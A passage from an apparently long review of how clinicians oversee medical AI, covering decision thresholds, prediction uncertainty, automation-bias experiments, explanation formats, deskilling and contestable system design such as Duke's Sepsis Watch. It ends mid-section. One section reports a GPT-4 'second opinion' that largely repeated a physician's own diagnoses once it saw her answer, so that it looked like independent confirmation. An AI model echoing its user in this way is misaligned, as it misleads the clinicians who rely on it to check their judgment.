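*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) reports a similar sensitivity. Two models diverged on 5.7% of the patient groups it examined. With five models, at least one pair diverged on 42.4% of the groups, though not all five met the paper's own standard for near-equal performance.

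### A fact that the model did not use

A fact that the model did not use is overruling evidence, in Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, if it would reverse the decision. With *X* for the model's inputs and *E* for the extra information, the condition is

$$d_X(x) \neq d_{X,E}(x,e)$$

Suppose a deterioration model uses only vital signs and blood results. It estimates a woman's risk at 4%, and the ward acts when a patient's risk is above 6%. Her nurse notices that she has suddenly become confused. If 20% of patients with the same readings and new confusion deteriorate, the ward should act, even though 4% was the right estimate for the readings alone.

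A fact that undermines the model's apparent reasoning overturns the output only if it also moves the probability across the threshold. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* gives the hypothetical example of software that predicts chronic fatigue in a vegan man, presumably because vegan diets tend to contain less iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron, so the usual link between diet and fatigue does not apply to him. But thalassaemia can itself cause anaemia and tiredness. His diagnosis is a good reason to review the prediction, but his risk may still be high.

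Usually no model includes the extra fact, so the overseer must use clinical knowledge to argue what effect it has. Freiesleben and colleagues expect this to become a negotiation. The argument is easier when the fact bears directly on an eligibility criterion, as when the clinicians testing TrialGPT 2.0 realised that a patient's earlier chemotherapy had been for a mistaken diagnosis.

### Whether more evidence means fewer errors

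The philosopher Rudolf Carnap's principle of total evidence holds that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. Freiesleben and colleagues support it with a theorem that decisions based on *X* and *E* together should produce no more errors on average than decisions based on *X* alone. The proof in their appendix assumes that both models give the true probabilities for their inputs. It then takes for granted that acting above the threshold produces the fewest errors.

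For a raw count of errors, that step is guaranteed only at a threshold of one half. Take the harms from earlier, 5 units for an unneeded intervention and 80 for failing to treat someone with the disease, which put the threshold at about 6%. A hundred patients have identical records and a 5% risk, so the model recommends treating none of them. A new fact then divides them into 50 with an 8% risk and 50 with a 2% risk, and the hospital treats the first 50:

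| | Without the new fact | With the new fact |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease left untreated | 5 | 1 |
| Patients treated unnecessarily | 0 | 46 |
| Total errors | 5 | 47 |
| Total harm | 400 | 310 |

The number of errors rises more than ninefold, yet the patients are better off. The theorem does hold at any threshold τ if each error counts according to the harm that the threshold implies:

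$$\text{weighted errors} = (1-\tau)\times\text{missed cases} + \tau\times\text{unneeded actions}$$

With these weights, acting and not acting have equal expected losses at a probability of τ, as in the earlier calculation, so the threshold rule minimises the weighted total for whatever information is available. Someone with extra information could ignore it, so the best rule that uses it cannot do worse on average. When τ is one half, the weights are equal and the theorem holds as Freiesleben and colleagues state it.

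Clinical thresholds are often far below 50%. The 2% threshold for leg clots implies that a missed clot is 49 times as bad as an unnecessary further test. A hospital that judged its nurses' overrides by counting all errors equally could discourage the overrides that help patients most.

Even the corrected theorem guarantees only an average improvement, so a true and relevant fact can still turn a correct decision about one patient into a wrong one. Nurses' estimates are also not the true probabilities that the proof requires. A real model can get worse when developers add an input but have data on too few patients to estimate its effect well.

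### Showing uncertainty in a risk

Most clinical models return a single number. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, argue that models should also show how much that number could vary. One method, bootstrapping, refits the model many times on random resamples of the original patients and records the spread of estimates for a given person. In a model the researchers built from only 500 patients to predict death after a heart attack, bootstrapping gave one person's estimated risk of 24% a 95% interval from about 8% to 58%.

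Uncertainty can even reverse the advice. In another of their examples, a man would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The model's equation gives 5.1%, but the average over the resampled models is 4.7%. Riley and colleagues prefer the average because it accounts for the model's uncertainty. Both figures are so close to 5% that his doctor has good reason to seek more information, whichever one the software displays.

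A wide interval does not always call for a review. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* points out that a range from 30% to 95% may not matter if every value in it counts as high risk. The overseer needs to see how much of the range lies on each side of the high-risk threshold.

Intervals like these are of little use if the model is poorly calibrated, meaning its estimated risks do not match how often the outcome occurs. Riley and colleagues give the example of a breast cancer model tested on new patients, where those with an estimated 20% risk of recurrence probably had an actual risk between 25% and 45%. If a hospital's threshold for extra treatment were just above 20%, every patient with a 20% estimate would have a strong objection to being left out.

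### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible labels instead of a single one, and aims to include the true label with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. Developers first set aside some labelled cases that the model did not learn from, called the calibration set. In a common version, the software scores each of these cases by how little probability the model gave to its true label:

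$$s_i = 1 - \hat p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score. If that score is 0.80, the software keeps every label with a probability of at least 20% for a new patient. If the model gives a sample of colon tissue a 55% chance of being normal lining, 30% of being cancer-associated and 10% of being muscle, the set contains the first two labels, so a pathologist should look at the sample.

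The method works when the new patient comes from the same population as the calibration cases. Her score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90.

Strictly, conformal prediction's 95% guarantee describes how often its sets include the correct diagnosis over many patients, and the rate may be lower for some kinds of patient. It is easy to misread as a probability for one patient. *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025), for example, explains a set containing diseases B and D as a 95% probability that the patient has one of them.

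Conformal prediction's coverage guarantee averages over possible calibration sets, but a hospital usually calibrates once. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues tested the effect of this on colon tissue, with a 90% coverage target, in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025). When they used only ten calibration cases, 19% of the calibrations produced prediction sets that contained the true label less than 85% of the time. With 200 cases, no calibration fell below 85%.

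Recent clinical results depend on how closely new patients resemble the calibration cases. In *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty*, a study of multiple sclerosis, the observed error rate closely matched the chosen one. *A Generalizable and Interpretable Framework for Molecular Subtype Classification* applied a pancreatic cancer model to a different group of patients, and the prediction sets contained the true label about 85% of the time at best, against a target of 95%.

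An overseer can use a prediction set with several labels to decide what to investigate. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) reports that when a cancer model's top label was wrong, the set contained the right one in 79.7% of cases. For one breast cancer patient, the set showed that her HER2 status, which affects the choice of treatment, was uncertain and needed another laboratory test. But larger sets contain the true label more often partly because they contain more labels. In *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification*, the sets often included classes that experts considered unlikely.

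An uncertainty display also cannot reveal a wrong input. The software could have put a narrow interval around the 72-year-old man's 12% even though the eGFR used to calculate it was 18 months old.

### When the software abstains

Software can also withhold an output when it is too uncertain. Lockfisch and colleagues tried a rule under which two, five or ten networks all had to agree on a label, and otherwise a person decided. The remaining labels were more accurate, but fewer images got one. On chest X-rays, the networks sometimes agreed on the wrong answer, which no such rule can detect.

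Abstention is supposed to leave clinicians where they would have been without the software. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 American clinicians, who decided on treatment for hospital patients with severe breathing problems. The figures cover conditions for which the software's prediction was nearly always wrong:

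| | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No software | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Software abstains | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions prevented the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the condition was absent, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. A trial coordinator could make the same mistake with the label "unresolved".

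The experiment probably makes abstention look better than it would be in practice. Jabbour and colleagues knew the correct diagnoses and hid every wrong prediction, while real software can only estimate which of its predictions are wrong. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites studies in which medical models rarely abstained where it mattered clinically. However, missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision support before, compared with 13 among the rest. Experience may help, but the experienced group also contained more physicians and more older clinicians.

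### What this evidence costs

Training 20 models takes much more computing than training one, and Freiesleben and colleagues note that each would have to meet the same standards of fairness and accountability. Riley and colleagues warn that bootstrapping is also demanding for deep learning and large datasets. A hospital that rents a commercial language model cannot retrain it. It could compare several vendors' models, but these come from different development processes, so the 35% calculation would not strictly apply.

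Vendors may refuse what-if access to protect their trade secrets. With enough queries, a person could also reconstruct a model or infer private information from it. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* therefore accepts a limit on queries and proposes that trained case workers help people use their queries well. In a hospital, a coordinator who knows the trial could fill that role. She should use her first queries on values she has reason to doubt.

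Review time may be the largest burden. If models give different results for 10% of 2,000 patients, and reading a chart takes 20 minutes, a coordinator needs about 67 hours to settle the 200 cases. She could start with patients whose inputs are old or contradictory, since a single test result may decide those cases.

Freiesleben and colleagues question whether an organisation that cannot support such challenges should automate its decisions. That standard is too strict for trial recruitment, because staff who search by hand also miss many eligible patients. A team without the resources for 20 models can still show coordinators the values behind each label, with their dates, and let them correct the record and rerun the search.

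## Whether explanations help clinicians catch errors

A reviewer can have the right values, a faithful explanation and a sound estimate of uncertainty and still accept a wrong output or reject a right one. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that human review relies on effective and consistent reviewers, and that reviewers are not always either. To learn whether an explanation helps, researchers have to count how often reviewers reject wrong outputs and how often they reject right ones.

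### Why both rates matter

Suppose software is right in 90 of 100 cases. A clinician corrects five of its ten mistakes but also overrides nine correct outputs. Together they get 86 cases right (81 + 5), four fewer than the software alone.

Let *a* be the share of outputs that are right, *c* the share of wrong outputs that she corrects, and *w* the share of right outputs that she wrongly overrides:

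$$\text{accuracy of the pair} = a(1-w) + (1-a)c = 0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.86$$

She improves on the software only if she corrects more outputs than she spoils, which requires

$$\frac{c}{w} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The overseer catches 50% of the software's mistakes and wrongly overrides 10% of its correct outputs, a ratio of 5. This is below the right-hand side, which is 9, so she makes the results worse. The same overseer will find it harder to improve the results as the software gets more accurate. If the software were right 99% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 99, so someone who caught half of its mistakes could wrongly override no more than about one in 200 correct outputs.

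This count treats all mistakes as equally bad, which they rarely are. If each of her five corrections found a cancer and each of her nine wrongful overrides called a healthy woman back for more tests, patients would probably be better off with the pair, even though the pair got 86 right and the software alone got 90.

How often people follow the software is a poor substitute for the two rates. Three overseers could each accept 86 of the same 100 outputs and get very different results:

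| Wrong outputs corrected (of 10) | Right outputs overridden (of 90) | Outputs accepted | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 86 | 96 |
| 5 | 9 | 86 | 86 |
| 0 | 14 | 86 | 76 |

Doctors can reach the same wrong diagnosis as a model without seeing its output, because a hard case can mislead both. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured this with 13 family doctors in Spain, who held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An assistant built on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses, which the doctors saw in about half of the consultations. When the assistant was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they could not. Showing the suggestion therefore accounted for at most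 17 percentage points of the agreement, and even that difference could be chance (*P* = 0.09).

### Trust and satisfaction

Researchers who evaluate explanations often ask clinicians what they think of them. Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 evaluations in clinical decision support in *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* and found that the typical one involved fewer than 25 clinicians. The best-known evaluation methods are interviews, questionnaires and asking people to think aloud while they work. These can reveal why an explanation confuses clinicians, but they do not measure how many wrong outputs clinicians accept.

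Gambetti and colleagues also report that explanations generally raised clinicians' trust and confidence. This is an improvement only if the clinicians also got better at telling correct outputs from incorrect ones. Otherwise, they will accept more of the software's mistakes.

Some studies measure accuracy without testing how clinicians respond to incorrect advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that it tested only correct advice. When all the advice is correct, anything that makes people agree with it more often will raise their scores, including an explanation that is persuasive but uninformative. Even studies with a low risk of bias can have this gap. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, rates only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias, and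 one of them was a survey in which 97 clinicians rated how well they understood heatmaps and how much they trusted them.

Clinicians' ratings of advice can also stay the same while their behaviour changes a lot. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave radiologists advice in three formats. The radiologists rated all three about equally helpful, but they followed wrong advice more than twice as often in one format as in the others.

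Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue in *Over-Relying on Reliance* that measures of reliance, and of accuracy on the software's own task, often fail to show when a tool is useful to clinicians. This is a fair warning, because a deterioration alert might be wrong about the patient's risk and still prompt a nurse to notice an untreated infection. But to find out whether its overseers catch mistakes, a hospital still has to count the ones they catch.

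### Heatmaps and biased models

The best-known experiment on explanations and wrong outputs is Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. In it, 457 American hospital clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Without software, they were right 73.0% of the time. They then saw the outputs of a reasonably accurate model for three patients and of a deliberately biased one for three others. The researchers randomly chose about half of the clinicians to see heatmaps as well. Accuracy changed from the 73.0% baseline as follows:

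| | Output only | Output with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about two (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2) of the eleven points lost with the biased models, so they may have helped a little or not at all.

The test described in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* was unusually favourable to heatmaps. One biased model, for example, gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia, and the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density. In Chapagai and colleagues' tests on ordinary errors, the heatmaps centred on the chest whether the finding was right or wrong. If clinicians follow a model whose heatmap highlights the bones, they are unlikely to do better when it highlights the lungs. Jabbour's explanation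 is that a clinician has to understand both what a heatmap is and what a particular one means.

Heatmaps also add little when the software is mostly right. The 2026 imaging review describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans, first unaided, then with a model's prediction, and then with both the prediction and a heatmap. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the prediction and to 88.5% with the heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and it may reflect a third look at the scan, since the heatmap always came last.

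### Wrong advice in fluent prose

Doctors can read a language model's advice without knowing how the model works, but its explanation of a wrong diagnosis can be as fluent as its explanation of a right one. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports an experiment on this risk with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

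Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7), averaged over all six cases. If the three unaltered recommendations had the same effect in both groups, the gap on the three altered ones was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants read the advice, and the gap would probably have been larger if everyone had. No group worked without ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

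A follow-up trial in 2026, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 trained physicians advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Some of them also saw ChatGPT's usual accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (1.4 to 13.9). The light marked which advice to doubt but gave no medical reasons. It might do less well in practice, because the trial used planted errors that the other models would not have made, whereas real errors are often shared by several models.

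### Which written explanation?

Spitzer and colleagues compared kinds of written explanation by asking 101 American radiologists to diagnose the same 20 cases from a medical journal's picture quiz, each with a short description and a CT or MRI image. One group worked alone. The other groups had advice from GPT-4, now an old model, as a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

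Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over working alone (5.3 to 19.2). The single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 and the list by 2.5, and either of those could be chance. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps doctors to spot and correct the model's errors. But they also recorded how often the radiologists' answer matched the model's first choice, and these figures suggest something else. The ranges depend on whether the explanation itself was correct:

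| Advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often when it came with step-by-step reasoning as when it was a single diagnosis with almost no explanation. Step-by-step reasoning seems to help them catch errors only when compared with the ranked list of five diagnoses, which did badly, perhaps because the list looks complete and discourages radiologists from considering others. Radiologists did accept correct advice more often with step-by-step reasoning than with a single diagnosis.

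The model was also correct more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases) than when it gave a single diagnosis (75%), so there was more correct advice to accept. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage after one statistical adjustment for this difference. But when Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the advantage was no longer significant. That comparison is strict because it excludes cases where the format changed the advice.

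The quality of the reasoning made little difference to whether radiologists followed a correct diagnosis. They followed it 94% of the time when the steps were faulty and 91% of the time when the steps were sound. They may have recognised the diagnosis for themselves, but if they had been using the reasoning to check it, the faulty steps should have deterred some of them.

Rejecting a wrong diagnosis is also easier than finding the right one. Radiologists rejected about 70% of the wrong step-by-step diagnoses, but their group still scored below the model's own 80%. Correct advice that they accepted accounts for at least 72 percentage points of their score, so they could have corrected at most about 37% of the model's wrong diagnoses. All the figures for wrong advice in that format come from only four patients, because the other 16 step-by-step diagnoses were right.

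### Rejecting advice that was right

Clinicians sometimes ignore good advice, a problem that gets less attention than automation bias. A 2026 trial in ordinary primary care, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, included software that raised a red alert when a language model flagged something in the clinician's notes as incorrect or harmful. Experts reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918, neutral in 40, and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573, and not at all in 232.

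The clinicians must have rejected at least 150 pieces of advice that the experts considered safe, even if they also rejected every unsafe and neutral piece. A doctor can have good grounds for declining safe advice, for example if the patient cannot afford the test, but the experts thought that only 284 of the 1,000 decisions were clinically justified. These decisions are better evidence about everyday behaviour than any experiment with written cases, although they concern only alerts that contradicted what the clinician had already written, when people are most likely to resist.

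Reluctance to follow algorithms is called algorithm aversion. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) reports that roughly three quarters of studies on the subject have found it, even when people knew the algorithm was more accurate. It also reports that the aversion is strongest among highly trained experts. The same people can rely on algorithms too little in some cases and too much in others, as Parikh's prescreening staff did on different criteria.

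### What makes an error easier to catch

People are more likely to defer to software when its output is hard to verify independently, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review. This fits a trial in which overseers did well. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026), general cardiologists worked with AMIE, Google's medical language model. They reported clinically significant made-up content in 6.5% of its responses and usually caught it, and their assessments had fewer errors overall with the model's help. In one example, AMIE described a feature of the heart muscle that the scan report did not explicitly mention. A cardiologist can check that by reading the report. (The 6.5% comes from the cardiologists themselves, so it may leave out content that they failed to notice.)

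If an explanation's value depends on how easily it can be checked, it should help most when it points to a fact the overseer can look up. A coordinator can compare "eGFR of 28, measured 18 months ago" with the chart in a minute, but a radiologist reading four paragraphs of plausible reasoning has no chart that shows whether the conclusion is right. This would account for the disappointing results of the experiments on heatmaps and diagnostic reasoning, but neither experiment tested it directly.

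Time probably matters too. Spitzer and colleagues set no time limit, and the Pakistani physicians had more than 12 minutes per case. Radiologists in the German screening programme spent a median of 16 seconds on an examination that the software had tagged normal. That is too short to study an explanation closely, so clinicians in practice may catch fewer errors than these experiments suggest.

Experience helps, though less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong:

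| Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups differed by less than three points when the suggestions were right, so a hospital that tested its readers only on correct outputs would have seen almost no benefit from experience. However, every mammogram came with a suggestion, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (2025), radiographers were somewhat more accurate than students whether the AI was right or wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants in that study viewed the images on their own devices, which may have hidden some of the radiographers' skill.

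### Who should judge first

A doctor who sees the software's answer first may anchor on it, adjusting too little away from it, while one who commits to her own answer first may defend it. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders with 70 American physicians and a version of GPT-4 set up to discuss each case. After the physician and the software had each given an answer, the software listed where they agreed and disagreed and criticised each diagnosis.

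Physicians scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they used the AI as a second opinion and 85% when they used it first. The overall difference between the two orders could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts a patient would notice, scores were 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) when physicians used the AI first.

This doesn't show which order is better for catching errors. The AI alone scored between 87% and 90%, so anything that made physicians follow it more closely would have raised their scores. Following a less accurate model more closely would lower them. The second-opinion group is more informative because the researchers could compare each physician's answers before and after seeing the AI's. Scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Yet 97% of that group said the AI's recommendations had made them more confident in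 their list of diagnoses.

The second opinion was also less independent than it looked. When the physician answered first and the software had access to her answer, its list included all three of her diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the software answered first. A physician may mistake a repeat of her own diagnosis for confirmation, although the software might not have suggested it without her answer.

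### Loss of skill

Automation bias affects decisions people make while using the software. Deskilling, the loss of skill as people practise a task less, builds up over months or years and shows most clearly when the software is wrong or unavailable. Medical Economics reports that researchers have documented deskilling among endoscopists who had used AI during colonoscopies.

The danger is that the share of errors an overseer corrects, *c*, falls while the software's accuracy stays the same or improves. Their combined results could still be rising, so nobody would notice the decline from those results alone. A trial coordinator who reads only the charts the software has flagged gets less practice at finding eligible patients in an unsorted pile, and she would need that skill to notice that the software had missed one.

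The experiments on explanations each tested people over a short period, so they cannot detect long-term effects on clinicians' skills. A format that helps a radiologist today might, after two years, leave her less able to read a scan without it, or it might teach her something. Hospitals could find out by periodically having staff judge a sample of cases unaided and comparing the results over the years.

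### The case for leaving the overseer out

If overseers introduce more errors than they correct, a hospital could improve its results by removing the overseers. The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, that this will soon be true of much of the thinking work in medicine. They expect autonomous systems to be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030.

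The main evidence Emanuel and his co-authors cite, as Medical Economics summarises it, is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI, at least 20 of them in medicine. People who were better than the AI did better with it than alone, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results significantly worse than the AI's own. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies likewise found that teams of physicians and AI did not outperform AI alone. Emanuel and his co-authors blame algorithm aversion and loss of skill. They compare medicine to chess, where people once improved on the computer's moves but no longer did by 2017.

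In trials with language models, physicians using a model have mostly not outperformed the model alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. Everett and colleagues used the same cases and narrowed the gap with their structured discussion, but their physicians still did not beat the AI. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled such studies in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* and found that clinicians using a model did not consistently outperform the model alone, though they consider the evidence very uncertain.

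The American Medical Association disagrees with the essay. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that physicians have to stay in the loop, and doubted that anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. He may be right about what patients want, but that doesn't show who makes fewer mistakes. Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, urges caution based on medicine's decades of experience with quality improvement. The primary-care trial gives this caution some support. Most of the alerts its experts reviewed were sound, but the trial found no evidence that the software changed antibiotic prescribing or the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure.

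Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, who helped write the essay, have a financial interest in its conclusion. Neal runs the health company Curai Health, and Vinod has invested in it and in OpenAI. The essay does include the caveats that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases and that a few recent studies found physicians as good as AI or better, for instance when a patient's illness looked unusual.

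The comparison between AI alone and the pair also assumes that the person reviews every case. The overseer in the 100-case example, with her ratio of 5, lowers accuracy when the software is right 90% of the time. She raises it whenever the software is right less than about 83% of the time, because 0.83/0.17 is about 5. On cases where the software is right only 60% of the time, she would raise accuracy to 74%. If the software can identify those cases, and if her rates stay the same on them, the hospital would do best to have her review only those. The meta-analysis averages over people and tasks, so it does not rule out a benefit from review where the software is weak.

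The reliance on written cases is a more serious weakness. In most of these experiments, the doctor and the model receive the same description, so the doctor cannot contribute a fact that the model lacks. Clinicians overseeing a model in practice sometimes can. For example, those testing TrialGPT 2.0 realised that a patient's earlier chemotherapy had been for a mistaken diagnosis.

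## Designing systems and workflows for disagreement

A clinician who has information the model lacks can get an output corrected only if her hospital gives her a way to do it. She needs to see what the output is based on and reach someone who can act on her objection, and someone then has to fix the fault. Designers have worked on this problem under the name "contestability" since 2017.

### From feedback for therapists to a general framework

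The designer Tad Hirsch and colleagues introduced the idea of designing for contestability in *Designing Contestability* (2017), while building CORE-MI, software that rates counsellors. It analyses a recorded session, counts helpful behaviour such as open questions and unhelpful behaviour such as unsolicited advice, and scores the counsellor on qualities such as empathy. A manager could easily use these scores against counsellors who had no way to challenge them.

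Kluttz, Kohli and Mulligan's *Shaping Our Tools* summarises three principles that Hirsch's team drew from this work. Developers should improve accuracy by releasing the software in stages to expert users who can comment on it. Users should be able to break down a total score and trace each prediction back to what produced it. They should also be able to record disagreements, which can reveal harm that is visible only across many cases.

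Hirsch, Soma and Merced (2018), in *It's hard to argue with a computer*, report interviews with 21 counsellors who had each received CORE-MI's scores for a mock session. Experienced counsellors tended to question scores that didn't match their own view of the session, while novices seemed willing to accept the scores because they looked objective. Northeastern University (2018) reports that the software was about 90% accurate compared with a human expert, so a novice who accepted every score would sometimes learn the wrong lesson. The interviews collected opinions and did not measure how many wrong scores the counsellors could correct.

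Kluttz and his co-authors extend the idea to other professions. Their main example is lawyers who use software to find relevant documents. They object to designs that treat a challenge as an exception, handled by an appeal outside the tool. In their view, professionals should be able to question and correct the software as they work, and should set its thresholds and be able to see them. They present this as a research agenda and report no new system or test. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) distinguishes this kind of design, which serves expert users, from systems that let the people affected by a decision challenge it.

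Kars Alfrink and colleagues later combined both kinds in one framework. It has five features, listed here as Maoro and Geierhos (2025) describe them in *Contestable AI for criminal intelligence analysis*, with invented examples from prescreening:

| Feature | What it could mean in prescreening |
|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | A second model checks each rejection before it takes effect |
| Interactive control | The coordinator corrects a value or changes a label |
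| Explanations | The screen shows the criterion and the passage behind the label |
| Requests for human review | A patient's doctor asks staff to look again at a rejection |
| Tools for outside scrutiny | Patient groups can read how the system works and how often it errs |

The framework adds six practices for developers, from assessing possible harm before development to monitoring the system after release. Maoro and Geierhos used the framework to build a web application that extracts people, places and events from police reports and lets investigators challenge the results. The application is a proof of concept, so it shows that developers can build these features but not whether users catch more errors with them.

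### Sepsis Watch and the nurses who made it usable

The fullest account of such a workflow in a hospital is *The Human Body is a Black Box*, in which Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019) describe how they built Sepsis Watch for the emergency department at Duke University Hospital. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can cause organs to fail. The hospital's earlier sepsis alert software produced more than 100 pop-ups a day for some patients, and staff cancelled 86% of its notifications.

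A neural network estimates each adult patient's risk of sepsis every hour. Patients whose risk is above 60% appear in red in an iPad app, which a nurse from the hospital's rapid response team monitors. She phones the emergency physician about every patient in red and every patient who already meets the criteria for sepsis. She may not diagnose or treat sepsis herself. The physician, who never sees the app, decides whether to treat. If the physician decides not to, the nurse moves the patient to a "Screened" page. Otherwise, she follows the patient until staff have completed every recommended step.

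The team chose not to explain individual scores. Experts often disagree about who has sepsis, and the recommended treatment is the same whatever the cause, so the team doubted explanations would help. It relied instead on tests with local data, a three-month silent run before launch, and a one-page "Model Facts" sheet based on a drug label. The sheet warns staff that the model does not explain high scores and that nobody has tested it in intensive care.

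Only 20% of the model's high-risk alerts were correct at this threshold, so a nurse could expect most of her calls about patients in red to be false alarms. Physicians sometimes responded with indifference or suspicion, according to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. When they asked why the software had picked a patient, the nurse Dina Sarro said, "I wouldn't have a good answer because it's based on an algorithm." She and her colleagues developed their own ways of making the calls acceptable. For example, they used their knowledge of the team's schedules, according to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*. Elish and Watkins call this repair work in *Repairing Innovation* because the software had disturbed the usual relations between nurses and physicians, and the nurses had to mend them.

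Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis* reports that the share of sepsis patients who received all the recommended steps rose from 28% before the launch to 63% in the first two quarters afterwards. The improvement is large, but there was no comparison group, and the figure measures whether staff followed the steps, not whether more patients survived. Duke's clinicians had blamed most treatment failures on poor follow-up rather than late detection, so a nurse who tracks every patient could account for much of the gain, even with a mediocre model.

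Sepsis Watch met some of the conditions for contesting an output. Physicians could examine the patient and reject an alert, but they could not see the readings behind the score, and rejecting an alert did not change the score. Staff had a better way to raise complaints about the system as a whole. Nurses reported problems to the project team, and a committee of hospital leaders met every month and made a handful of changes to the workflow. Sendak and colleagues also found that staff may have trusted the model too much at first and adjusted with experience.

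### Ignoring, trusting and negotiating

Treatment advice leaves more room for disagreement than an alert because a doctor can accept part of it. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) examined this in a simulation in which 24 intensive-care clinicians treated recorded sepsis cases over Zoom while thinking aloud. The advice came from the AI Clinician, a model trained on data from 18,143 patients. It sorts patients into 750 groups and recommends one of 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure.

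Each clinician decided one case unaided and three with advice, so there were 72 decisions with advice. The researchers grouped the clinicians by how they used it:

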